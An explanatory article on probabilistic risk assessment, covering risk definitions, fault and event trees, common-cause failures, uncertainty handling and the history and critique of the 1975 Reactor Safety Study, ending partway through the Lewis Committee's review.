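# Probabilistic risk assessment of catastrophes that have never occurred

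## How a probability is built for an accident nobody has seen

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured way of estimating which accidents can happen in a system, how likely each one is and what harm it would do. Engineers developed it for machines whose worst accidents are too rare to count, especially nuclear reactors and spacecraft, and researchers have recently tried to apply parts of it to advanced artificial intelligence. Insurers can measure how often cars crash by counting past crashes, but the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) could not do this for reactor cores melting. Commercial reactors of the type it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without melting their fuel, so the study had to estimate the risk.

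In PRA, analysts estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into smaller events. A core melt may never have happened, but power lines go down every year, valves stick, and operators misread their instruments. They list the sequences of such events that would end in disaster, estimate a probability for each step from data or by judgment, and combine the results. Most disputes about the method concern whether the list of sequences is complete enough, or whether the steps are as independent as the calculation assumes.

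### Risk as a list of scenarios

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from two American consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Let s stand for a scenario, p for its probability and x for the damage it does. The risk is then the whole set of triplets:

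R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works from the same questions, as Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a short history that the agency published, explains.

Many engineers use a shorter definition, which TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, and a hypothetical example shows why. One plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing 10,000. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but hardly any town would regard them as equivalent. Kaplan and Garrick therefore kept the whole list of scenarios, sorted it by severity, and, at each level of damage, added up the probabilities of everything at least that bad. They regarded the falling curve traced by these sums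 as the risk. Reducing the curve to its average discards most of the information.

On this view, risk also depends on the observer. Kaplan and Garrick recalled a case in Los Angeles where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in for his letters was perfectly safe, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Each person's probability reflects what he knows, so measuring the mailbox alone can't settle which one is right.

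### Counted frequency and degree of belief

To keep this from becoming mere opinion, Kaplan and Garrick used separate terms for two things that people usually call probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 tosses. It is a hard number even if the trials exist only in a thought experiment. They used "probability" to mean a degree of belief, and they fixed its scale with a lottery basket holding coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person feels that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. The same person can then use that scale for a horse race or for an accident that can happen only once.

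PRA needs both frequency and degree of belief. If someone could run a reactor for millions of years and count the core melts, the count would give their frequency. Nobody knows that frequency, so the analyst assigns probabilities to its possible values. The analyst might be 50% confident that it is below 1 in 20,000 per year and 95% confident that it is below 1 in 4,000. Kaplan and Garrick called this format "probability of frequency". Published PRA results are usually based on a range of values like this, even when the summary gives only one figure.

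Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising the spread when evidence E comes in. If λ (lambda) is the unknown frequency,

p(λ | E) = p(λ) × p(E | λ) / p(E)

where p(λ) is the belief held before the evidence (the prior) and p(E | λ) is how probable the evidence would be if the frequency were λ. Kaplan and Garrick's example is a turbine that trips, meaning that it shuts itself down. General engineering knowledge and the experience of similar plants go into the prior, and the plant's own count of trips is the evidence.

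Kaplan and Garrick held that personal judgment should not affect the result, because two rational observers with identical evidence must arrive at identical risks. In practice, estimates have differed widely. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) compared the figures that the NRC and the industry had separately calculated for ten serious safety violations found since 2000. On average, the industry's figure was 12.7% of the NRC's. The Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group Lochbaum was writing for, chose the ten cases, but such a wide gap between specialists analysing the same violation is hard to explain by selection alone.

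Judgment need not make the numbers worthless. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, pointed to horse racing, where the odds at the start are nothing but opinion and yet agree remarkably well with results over the long run. They also noted that nobody working on the *Reactor Safety Study* had supplied an opinion about the probability of a core melt as a whole. The opinions concerned individual steps, mostly of kinds that experienced engineers had seen. Lewis and colleagues worried about the exceptions, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel, where the engineers had no experience to draw on. (Expert elicitation, the formal collection of such judgments, later became a subject of its own.)

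### One accident and two trees

In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford works, which ran plutonium-producing reactors for the U.S. government, proposed treating a reactor disaster as a chain of small malfunctions. Analysts would examine each link and combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures this way. According to Bartel, its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields.

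The fault tree is a better tool for organising the chain. Watson, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, devised it in the early 1960s for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. According to *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, almost ten years later Vesely of the Idaho Nuclear Corporation worked out how to calculate a system's failure frequency over time from such a diagram. By then the nuclear industry had borrowed the idea from aerospace.

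A hypothetical plant draws its electricity from outside lines and loses that supply 0.1 times a year, or once a decade on average. It has two backup generators, A and B, each of which fails to start 3% of the times it is needed. How often will the plant lose all power?

An event tree starts from the initiating event, here the loss of outside power, and runs forward in time. At each safeguard it splits into a branch for success and a branch for failure. If generator A starts, the plant is safe and the branch ends. If A fails, the analyst moves on to generator B. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that path's ending. The ending in which both generators fail has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.00009, or 9 in 100,000 per year. A real plant has many initiating events and many safeguards, and the analyst adds up the frequencies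 of all the endings in which the core is damaged. As Lochbaum describes it, event trees lay out the sequences and fault trees supply the probabilities at each split.

A fault tree starts with the failure the analyst wants to explain, called the top event, and traces its causes backward through logical gates. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if everything beneath it has failed, and an OR gate does so if anything beneath it has failed. For the top event "total loss of power", an AND gate joins three conditions: outside power is gone, generator A has failed and generator B has failed. Beneath "generator A has failed" is an OR gate joining a flat battery, an empty fuel tank and a jammed valve, any of which would stop the generator. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the inputs are independent, and they very nearly add at an OR gate if they are small. For example, if the battery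 fails 1% of the time and the other causes together occur 2% of the time, the generator fails just under 3% of the time.

Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) advised analysts to stop a fault tree at components for which they can obtain failure data, in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the manual that the NRC issued for its staff and contractors. The plant in the example has no record of total power losses, but a modest programme of test starts would show whether a generator fails 3% or 10% of the time.

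The tree also yields a list of minimal cut sets. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a help page for reliability software, defines a cut set as a set of basic events that together cause the top event. The set is minimal if removing any event would stop it from being a cut set. If each generator's failure counts as one basic event, the example has a single minimal cut set, in which outside power is lost and generators A and B both fail. All three events must occur to cause the top event.

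### When both generators fail for the same reason

The reassuring figure comes from multiplying 0.03 by 0.03, which is valid only if one generator's failure doesn't change the odds that the other fails. Two generators on one site probably came from the same factory. They may also share a maintenance crew and a fuel supplier, in which case a bad batch of fuel would stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

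The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It assigns a fixed fraction of each component's failures, beta, to causes that disable all the components at once. Take beta as 10%. Of the 3% failure probability, 0.3% then belongs to the shared cause and 2.7% to causes peculiar to one machine. The probability that both generators fail is

0.003 + 0.027 × 0.027 ≈ 0.0037

and multiplying by 0.1 losses of outside power a year gives about 3.7 in 10,000, four times the earlier answer.

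| Ending after outside power is lost | Per year, independent failures | Per year, 10% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| A fails, B starts | 0.0029 | 0.0026 |
| Both fail | 0.00009 | 0.00037 |

The shared cause C appears under both generators in the fault tree, so "A has failed" becomes "A alone or C", and "B has failed" becomes "B alone or C". In fault-tree algebra, where a plus sign means OR and a product means AND, (A + C)(B + C) reduces to AB + C, because C alone disables both generators. With L for the loss of outside power, the minimal cut sets are now {L, A, B} and {L, C}. The new set, {L, C}, accounts for about 80% of the total probability.

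If failures were independent, a third identical generator would cut the risk by a factor of about 33. With 10% of failures shared, it cuts the risk only from 3.7 to about 3.0 in 10,000, because the same bad fuel would stop the third generator too. A differently built generator with its own fuel supply would reduce the risk far more.

The fraction that most affects the result is also the hardest to observe. At these rates, a shared failure occurs about once in 330 joint tests, so a plant that started both generators every month would wait nearly 28 years, on average, to see one. Analysts therefore estimate the fraction by pooling data from many plants, or they rely on judgment.

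The beta-factor model doesn't catch every dependence either. A flood could bring down the outside lines and disable both generators, which would make it a minimal cut set with one member. If such a flood came once in 2,000 years, it would add 5 in 10,000 per year to the estimate, more than everything else in the tree combined. If the analyst never thinks of the flood, the diagram will look just as complete without it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, cautions that a fault tree covers only the faults that its analyst considers realistic. The gates also allow only two states, working and failed. Lewis and colleagues observed that real valves sometimes only leak and that fires vary in severity, which a diagram of yes-or-no branches can represent only roughly.

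### Medians, means and error factors

Inputs such as the 3% are uncertain, and the *Reactor Safety Study* described nearly all of its inputs with a lognormal distribution. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The distribution is described by a median, which the true value is judged equally likely to be above or below, and an error factor. The true value is as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it. By convention, dividing and multiplying the median by the error factor gives a range judged 90% likely to contain the true value, so a median of 3% with an error factor of 3 gives a range from 1% to 9%. The long upper tail pulls the mean above the median. The mean equals the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the natural logarithm of the error factor divided by 1.645. For an error factor of 3 the mean is 1.25 times the median, for 10 it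 is 2.7 times, and for 30 it is 8.5 times. The mean gives the expected number of accidents, so a reader who mistakes the median for the mean will expect too few.

Uncertainty also grows as analysts combine inputs. If both generators share one uncertain failure probability with an error factor of 3, the probability that both fail is its square, which has an error factor of 9. Assuming a lognormal distribution seems to cause less error than one might expect. Lewis and colleagues found that some of the data in the *Reactor Safety Study* did not look lognormal at all, but judged that the poor fits would seldom throw an estimate off by more than a factor of two or three.

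### What a clean record proves

The remaining option is to skip the trees and rely on experience. By 1978, the largest commercial reactors had accumulated about 300 reactor-years, according to Lewis and colleagues. No core had melted, and they wrote that this could provide at best an upper bound on the core melt frequency (the expected number of melts per reactor per year).

If accidents occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T, so for 300 reactor-years without an accident, the upper bound is about 1 in 100 per reactor-year.

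A Bayesian analyst estimates a probability distribution for the failure rate, starting from a prior. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, designed to carry very little information. With no failures in T years, it gives a mean estimate of 0.5/T, as if half a failure had occurred. For 300 reactor-years, that is 1 in 600 per reactor-year. Atwood (2014), in *Zero Failure Data*, classes both methods as pessimistic because each relies on the record alone, and a short record cannot rule out high failure rates.

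The *Reactor Safety Study* put the core melt frequency at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Operating experience alone would bring the 95% upper bound down to that level only after about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt. A fleet of 100 reactors, which the study expected by about 1980, would take 600 years to accumulate that many. The U.S. Navy had about 2,000 more reactor-years, though Lewis and colleagues considered their relevance questionable. Including them all lowers the bound only to about 1 in 770.

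The record was also little help in choosing between rival estimates. If the true frequency was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of 300 reactor-years without a core melt was 98.5%. If it was ten times higher, the chance was still 86%. The record also barely changes an estimate that starts from engineering analysis. One method Atwood describes uses a prior that is as vague as possible except that its mean matches the engineers' figure. If that mean is 1 in 20,000, adding 300 reactor-years without a melt moves it to 1 in 20,600.

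The study reported a probability of 1 in 20,000, which is 200 times lower than the 1 in 100 that experience could support, so analysis has to account for the entire difference. Atwood lists two further sources of information: records of similar equipment, and the division of a complex system into parts that do have failure data. PRA relies on both, but neither helps with an accident that is missing from the PRA's list of accidents.

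Kaplan and Garrick answered that objection by proposing one more entry on the list, a category for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, and estimating its frequency like any other. The evidence is that no such scenario has yet occurred, which Bayes' theorem can use as it would any count. They added that every alternative to a reactor has unlisted accidents too, so an incomplete list is no argument for one option over another. That holds only if the alternatives are equally unfamiliar, because a technology that has operated for a century has had much more time for unforeseen accidents to come to light.

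Their proposal can also make unlisted accidents dominate the estimate. With the Jeffreys prior, 300 accident-free reactor-years give these accidents a frequency of 1 in 600 per reactor-year, about 33 times the study's figure for core melt. To keep their share small, the analysts need a prior that already treats unlisted accidents as rare. With so short a record, that prior has to come mostly from confidence in their own list.

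## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. It traced possible accidents from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe or lost power line, to the number of people who might die. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, launched the study in 1972. By then, the agency had had estimates of how bad a reactor accident might be for fifteen years, but it had no credible figure for how likely one was.

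### A worst case with no probability

The AEC's usual approach to safety relied on engineers' judgment rather than numerical probabilities to decide which accidents were credible. Designers then showed that the plant could cope with each of those accidents. As Bartel explains, a loss of outside power counted as credible but a meteor strike did not.

In 1957 Congress was considering the Price-Anderson bill, under which the government would help compensate the public after a reactor accident. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how much damage an accident could do, and Brookhaven National Laboratory responded with a report, WASH-740. Brookhaven assumed that a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) failed. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), it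 estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts, who suggested that the probability of such an accident was around 1 in a million per reactor-year, but it conceded that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. According to Bartel, some experts refused to give a number because doing so would support the idea that one could be found.

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, expecting newer safety systems to lower the estimated death toll. The estimate instead rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had grown and held more radioactive material. The AEC then sought an estimate of how likely such an accident was. Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, used the short operating record to conclude that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. For a fleet of 1,000 reactors,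 that would allow up to two a year. A second estimate, which combined judgment with failure data and system diagrams, put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The highest and lowest figures from the two estimates differ by a factor of 20 trillion. Bartel attributes the more optimistic range to the contractor and does not mention the 1 in 500 figure. The AEC's regulatory staff found the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

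As reactors grew larger, the case for relying on containment also weakened. In 1966 the AEC's advisers recognised that the molten core of a large reactor might melt through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that the industry could then no longer claim that a severe accident would do the public no harm, so it had to argue that such an accident was very improbable. General Electric put the chance of its reactors failing to shut down when they needed to at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while AEC staff favoured 1 in 1,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the company's figure "nonsense".

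Outside pressure made this technical problem political. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update, and the AEC refused but promised him a new study. Environmental law now required the agency to describe the hazards of each plant it licensed. The AEC left out the worst accidents because, it said, their probability was about 1 in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to support that claim with more than judgment.

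### "Do we dare"

In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan the work. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered, according to Wellock. He had written earlier that the available techniques could not guarantee that an analyst had considered every way of failing, that the models matched real accidents, or that the failure data were adequate. Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision. Hanauer accepted that they might have to learn by trying, since a study of consequences alone would be another WASH-740.

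Others at the AEC were thinking about public opinion. Its general manager hoped the new report would "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey remembered the failed update and did not want Rasmussen to study consequences until he had convincing probabilities. In May 1973 Rasmussen persuaded him with a rough estimate of 1 in a million for a core melt with serious health effects, and a worst case of 1,400 early deaths once in 10 billion years. Wellock describes this estimate as based more on judgment than on method, because Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then. That September Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

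Rasmussen worked part-time, and Saul Levine, an AEC official, ran the project from day to day. It employed 60 people and various consultants, took three years and 70 person-years of work, and cost about $4 million. Boeing supplied fault-tree analysts, and several national laboratories contributed data and models. Congress broke up the AEC during the study, so its successor as regulator, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the final report in October 1975.

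The team analysed two plants. Surry 1 was a pressurized-water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. Peach Bottom 2 was a boiling-water reactor, in which the water turns to steam in the reactor vessel. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start up. The team then applied its results to the expected fleet of 100 reactors. It argued that this would overstate the risk, because most of the 100 were newer designs and the AEC had tightened its requirements since 1966, when design work on the two plants began.

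### From a broken pipe to a casualty count

The team first asked where a plant keeps its radioactive material and concluded that only melting fuel could release large amounts of it. This narrowed the search to events that could overheat the core. Fuel can melt even after a reactor shuts down, because radioactive decay continues to produce heat. This heat is at first a few percent of full power, which is enough to melt the fuel if it isn't cooled.

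The initiating events fell into two groups, loss-of-coolant accidents and transients. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or vessel breaks and the cooling water escapes. The team estimated that a break more than 6 inches across would occur about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a break between half an inch and 2 inches across about once in 1,000. Transients are all other disturbances that require a shutdown. A plant had about ten of these a year, including a few planned ones.

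The team had planned to use only fault trees, but found that they described the interactions between safety systems poorly, so it added event trees to define the possible accident sequences. One simplified example starts with a large pipe break and has four safeguards: electric power, emergency cooling, removal of radioactivity from the air, and containment. Since each safeguard can work or fail, there are 16 sequences. But the last three safeguards all need electricity, so the eight sequences in which the power fails reduce to one.

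The team then used fault trees to calculate the probability that each safeguard would fail. A few hundred reactor-years of experience were too few to give failure rates for most components, so the team took most rates from other industries, such as coal-fired and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants, where conditions are often similar. Specialists raised the rates for equipment that would have to work amid radiation or hot steam. Most rates had an error factor of 3 or 10, and a few had one of 30. A computer drew a random value from each component's range, calculated the system's failure probability, and repeated this many times to obtain a range for the whole system.

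The team included human errors in the same trees. After a pipe break, for example, emergency pumps first inject fresh water, and an operator later has to reset the system to recirculate water collected at the bottom of the building. At the pressurized-water plant, the chance of failure at this changeover depended largely on the operator. The team also looked for common-cause failures where one person would perform several steps or one crew would service several components together. In many systems, errors in operation, testing and maintenance added more to the failure probability than broken hardware did.

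This procedure yielded about 1,000 sequences ending in a core melt. The team grouped them by the physical course of the accident and calculated how much of each of 54 radioactive isotopes would escape. It sorted the results into nine release categories for the pressurized-water reactor and five for the boiling-water reactor. In category 2 for the pressurized-water reactor, about 70% of the core's iodine reaches the outside air. In category 7, the molten core sinks through the concrete floor into the ground, where the soil traps most of the radioactivity, and only about 0.002% of the iodine escapes.

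The last stage concerned weather and people. The team used a year of hourly weather records from each of six typical sites and drew 90 starting times, giving each a probability of 1 in 90. It divided the land around the reactors into 16 wedges and used census data to count the people in each. It assumed that people downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate, at rates taken from past evacuations for other emergencies. A dose of 510 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) would kill half of those who received it. The probability of any outcome was then

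P(release) × P(weather) × P(population)

over 140,000 combinations. The team considered the objection that these are not fully independent, because a violent storm might itself cause an accident, and answered that the same storm would disperse the radioactivity quickly.

### Two sequences from the pressurized-water reactor

The published arithmetic is easiest to follow for an accident that starts with the loss of outside power. The plant then depends on its auxiliary feedwater system, a backup that carries heat away from the reactor.

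| Step | Probability | Running total per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails | 0.2 per year | 0.2 |
| Auxiliary feedwater fails | 0.00015 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Outside power does not return within about an hour | 0.2 | 6 in a million |
| Power does not return in time for the containment's safety systems | 0.5 | 3 in a million |
| Pressure ruptures the containment | 0.6 | 2 in a million |

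The second row shows how the team handled dependence between failures. With outside power available, auxiliary feedwater had a 0.00004 probability of failing. Without outside power, some of the pumps needed the plant's own diesel generators. The two reactors on the site shared one of these generators, which could supply only one reactor at a time, so the other had no power for part of its feedwater system. Multiplying by 0.00004 would have given an answer nearly four times too low.

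The most important sequence for large releases involved two check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. The reactor's cooling water was at 2,250 pounds per square inch, but an emergency cooling system connected to it had pipes built for only 600. The two valves, one behind the other, kept the high pressure out of those pipes. If both failed, the weaker pipes would almost certainly burst, leaving a hole about 6 inches across. The reactor would lose its cooling water and the emergency system for replacing it at the same time. The pipes would also burst in a building outside the containment, so the radioactivity would bypass the plant's main barrier.

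The team put the frequency of this accident at 4 in a million per reactor-year. Nobody could tell when one of the two valves had failed, so the first might stay stuck open for years, leaving the second as the only protection. Suppose each valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year. After ten years without a check, there is about a 1% chance that the first is already open, so the chance of the accident in the next year is about 1 in 100,000. If a crew tests the valves every month, the first can stay open for a month at most, and the yearly chance drops to about 1 in 12 million. For the real plant, the team calculated that independent monthly tests would cut the frequency by a factor of about 20.

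This accident made up only about 7% of the reactor's core melt frequency but about half the frequency of category 2. Small pipe breaks would cause more core melts, about 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year, but most of those melts would sink into the ground and release little radioactivity. A plant manager would therefore start with the small breaks to prevent core melts, but with testing two valves to protect people living nearby.

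The large pipe break, which designers had focused on most, accounted for only about 5% of the core melt frequency. A burst reactor vessel, at 1 in 10 million, added very little, and the team noted that it would have to be at least 100 times more likely to matter.

Transients contributed most of the risk at the boiling-water reactor. In the leading sequence, the systems that remove decay heat fail in 1.6 of every million shutdowns. At ten shutdowns a year, that is about 2 failures per 100,000 reactor-years. Failure to shut down was the next largest contributor. The team estimated its probability at about 1.2 in a million, some 800 times lower than the AEC staff's earlier figure and 500 million times higher than General Electric's.

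### What the study reported

The release categories add up to a core melt frequency of about 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year for the pressurized-water plant and 3 in 100,000 for the boiling-water plant. The country had about twice as many pressurized-water reactors, which makes the average 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave these results for early deaths, meaning those within about a year of the accident:

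| Outcome | One reactor, per year | 100 reactors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| About 3,300 early deaths, the largest number calculated | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from conditions outside the plant. The largest release follows somewhat less than 10% of core melts. The worst weather occurs less than 10% of the time, and fewer than 1% of the wedges around the reactors are densely populated. Multiplying these fractions shows that fewer than 1 core melt in 10,000 would have the worst result. The typical core melt in the study kills nobody and does less than $1 million of damage outside the plant.

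The study's worst case was similar to that of WASH-740. WASH-740 estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage, and the new study estimated 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion, though for a much larger reactor. The probability it assigned to this case, 1 in a billion, was new.

The team estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction, and its numbers of early deaths by a factor of 4. That puts the core melt frequency between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000, a range that Lewis and colleagues later judged too narrow.

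### Meteorites and air crashes

Few people would read the main report and its appendices, but the executive summary was short and compared the results with familiar dangers. According to its table, an air crash would kill 100 or more people once every two years, a fire once every seven years, and an earthquake once every twenty. An accident among 100 reactors would do so once in 100,000 years, as often as a meteorite. Charts showed that other accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. These comparisons grew out of a section that Ramey had added to the plan. Wellock connects them with the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean who wanted to reassure the public by comparing the risks and benefits of all technologies. In 1974 the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four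 of a kind at poker twice.

Bartel reports that critics objected that the odds of a poker hand and the frequency of air crashes are far more certain than anything in the study. Poker odds can be calculated from the deck, and the crash frequency comes from a long list of crashes, but the reactor figure rests on thousands of estimated steps. Notes under the charts gave uncertainty factors, but the curves showed estimates and counts in the same way.

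The choice to count early deaths made a larger difference. According to the summary, an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion per year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning. The main report estimated an average of 0.00003 early deaths per reactor-year, or 0.003 a year for 100 reactors. Dividing 0.003 by the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor gives 1 in 5 billion.

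Radiation also causes cancers that take decades to appear. The summary mentions these cancers, but its charts and the figure of 1 in 5 billion leave them out, on the ground that comparable data did not exist for other kinds of accident. For 100 reactors, the main report gives an expected 0.07 cancer deaths a year, continuing for about 30 years after an accident. That amounts to about 2 deaths for each year of operation, roughly 700 times the number of early deaths. The same total appears in another table of the summary, several pages after the 1 in 5 billion. At the 1-in-a-million level for one reactor, the tables give less than one early death but 170 cancer deaths a year, or around 5,000 over three decades. The team rightly pointed out that these deaths would be hard to detect among the 17,000 other cancer deaths in the exposed population each year, but that does not justify leaving them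 out of a comparison of deaths.

### Whether the team had missed anything

The executive summary addressed this question directly. The team had drawn on more than 20 years of earlier safety analysis and studied failures that nobody had analysed before, including the bursting of the reactor vessel. It had also considered earthquakes, floods, tornadoes and aircraft crashes. It gave three further reasons for confidence: it had identified every significant source of radioactivity in the plant, a large release required melted fuel, and engineers understood how fuel could melt. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that no one could prove the list complete, but considered it unlikely that a missing accident would change the total risk significantly.

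The physical argument is the strongest part of this answer. Every serious accident has to involve overheated fuel, so an analyst can work backward from that point without first imagining every cause. The argument is less useful for estimating frequencies, because an unforeseen cause may lead to a familiar kind of core melt and still make it more common than estimated from the trees. For example, the team had dismissed fire on qualitative grounds until a large cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant led it to make a rough calculation. It left sabotage out of the calculations because it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it.

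### Objections to the draft and the method

The AEC had published a draft in August 1974, with a core melt frequency of 1 in 17,000, and sent it to environmental groups, lawyers on both sides, manufacturers and utilities. About 90 letters came back. The team changed parts of the report in response and added an appendix answering the comments.

Critics often complained that the failure rates used in fault trees were too imprecise. The team replied that this confused two uses of the method. An engineer choosing between two designs may need an answer accurate to within a factor of three, but for an accident with a probability of 1 in a million, an error of a factor of ten in either direction may not change the practical conclusion. This reply works when the estimate is far from any threshold that matters, but it is weaker for core melt in a fleet of 100 reactors, where a factor of ten is the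 difference between one accident in 200 years and one in 20 years.

Critics could also point to the method's history. Bartel notes that NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s, obtained numbers with major uncertainties, and began to back away from the method at about the time the nuclear industry took it up. The team acknowledged that earlier estimates had usually been far too low compared with experience, which it attributed to neglecting dependence between failures. It reported that its own figures for whole systems closely matched the record wherever one existed. This agreement is evidence for the fault trees of individual systems, but it cannot confirm the frequency of a sequence in which several systems fail together, because there was no record of such sequences.

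Extrapolating from two plants to 100 was open to a different objection. The shared diesel generator and the untested check valves were details of one plant, and both markedly affected its result. Another plant might have neither weakness but a third that only an analysis of that plant would find. The team's argument that newer plants were safer applies to the average plant and is of little help in judging the worst of the 100.

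Opponents of nuclear power believed that the AEC had paid for the favourable answer it wanted. The internal record partly supports them, since Rasmussen was predicting good news in 1973, before the fault trees existed. Wellock stresses evidence against their view. Regulators had long thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, and the draft put the probability of a core melt about 60 times higher. It also traced most of the risk to small leaks, human error and common causes, which surprised even Rasmussen. But his 1973 figure of 1 in a million was for a core melt with serious health effects. The closest figure in the final report was even lower, at 1 in 3 million for an accident killing ten or more people within a year.

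## The Lewis Committee's review of 1978

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, held hearings on the *Reactor Safety Study* in June 1976. In March 1977 he asked the NRC to convene a group, including critics from outside the agency, to write a new executive summary. He explained in a later letter that the existing summary had "created a misleading impression" of how certain and comprehensive the study's conclusions were.

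The NRC declined to commission a new summary. It argued that the old one recorded the study team's views, and that a second version by other people would not change them. In July 1977 it instead set up a wider inquiry, the Risk Assessment Review Group, usually called the Lewis Committee after its chairman, the physicist Harold Lewis. The group had to clarify what the study had and had not achieved, assess other specialists' comments on it, and examine the state of risk assessment. It also had to recommend whether and how the NRC should use the method in regulating reactors.

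Lewis had led an American Physical Society study of reactor safety in 1975, and two other members of the committee, Robert Budnitz of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Frank von Hippel of Princeton, had worked on it. Von Hippel was a well-known critic of the *Reactor Safety Study*. Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven had directed reactor safety research for the government, and Walter Loewenstein worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, the research organisation of the American electricity companies. William Rowe came from the Environmental Protection Agency and Fredrik Zachariasen from the California Institute of Technology.

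The group was less independent of the study than this list suggests. Saul Levine, who had run the study day to day, recruited Lewis, and together they redrafted the charter and chose the members. In August 1978, a month before the group finished, Budnitz became Levine's deputy at the NRC. Lewis kept him in the group, arguing that other members had prior biases far more open to criticism and that the group was balanced as a whole. The report was severe, which suggests that these ties did little to soften it.

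### A sound method and an unreliable number

Lewis and colleagues reported in September 1978. They found the method of event trees and fault trees sound, since it only applies logic to a system's parts, and urged the NRC to use it more widely. They could not tell whether the study's core melt frequency was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. They called the bands "greatly understated" but could not say by how much.

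The committee could not tell whether the study's estimate of risk was too high or too low, because it had found errors in both directions. The study had given too little weight to common-cause failures and might have missed whole accident sequences, which would make its estimate too low. But it had given operators little credit for rescuing a plant, and regulators' habitual caution had influenced the values it chose for uncertain quantities, which would make the estimate too high. It also overstated the risk by "smoothing" the release categories. It added to each category 10% of the probability of its neighbours, so that some rare categories got nearly all their probability from the adjustment. The committee called this "plain wrong" and remarked that it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimated risk.

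Wider error bands pull the mean further above the median, so the verdict is less neutral about the danger than it may sound. If 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year is the median of a lognormal distribution, the mean is about 1 in 12,400 with the study's error factor of 5, and about 1 in 2,400 with an error factor of 30. The committee gave no replacement for the factor of 5, so nobody could say which mean to use.

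### Three control rods

The most criticized calculation concerned control rods, which a reactor drives into its core to stop the chain reaction. The study team had to estimate the probability that three given adjacent rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to go in. The team knew from experience that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, but it had no record of three adjacent rods failing together.

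It therefore used two models. In the first, the rods fail independently, and the probability is

(10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹²

In the second, on 1% of the occasions when one rod fails, all of them do, which gives

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

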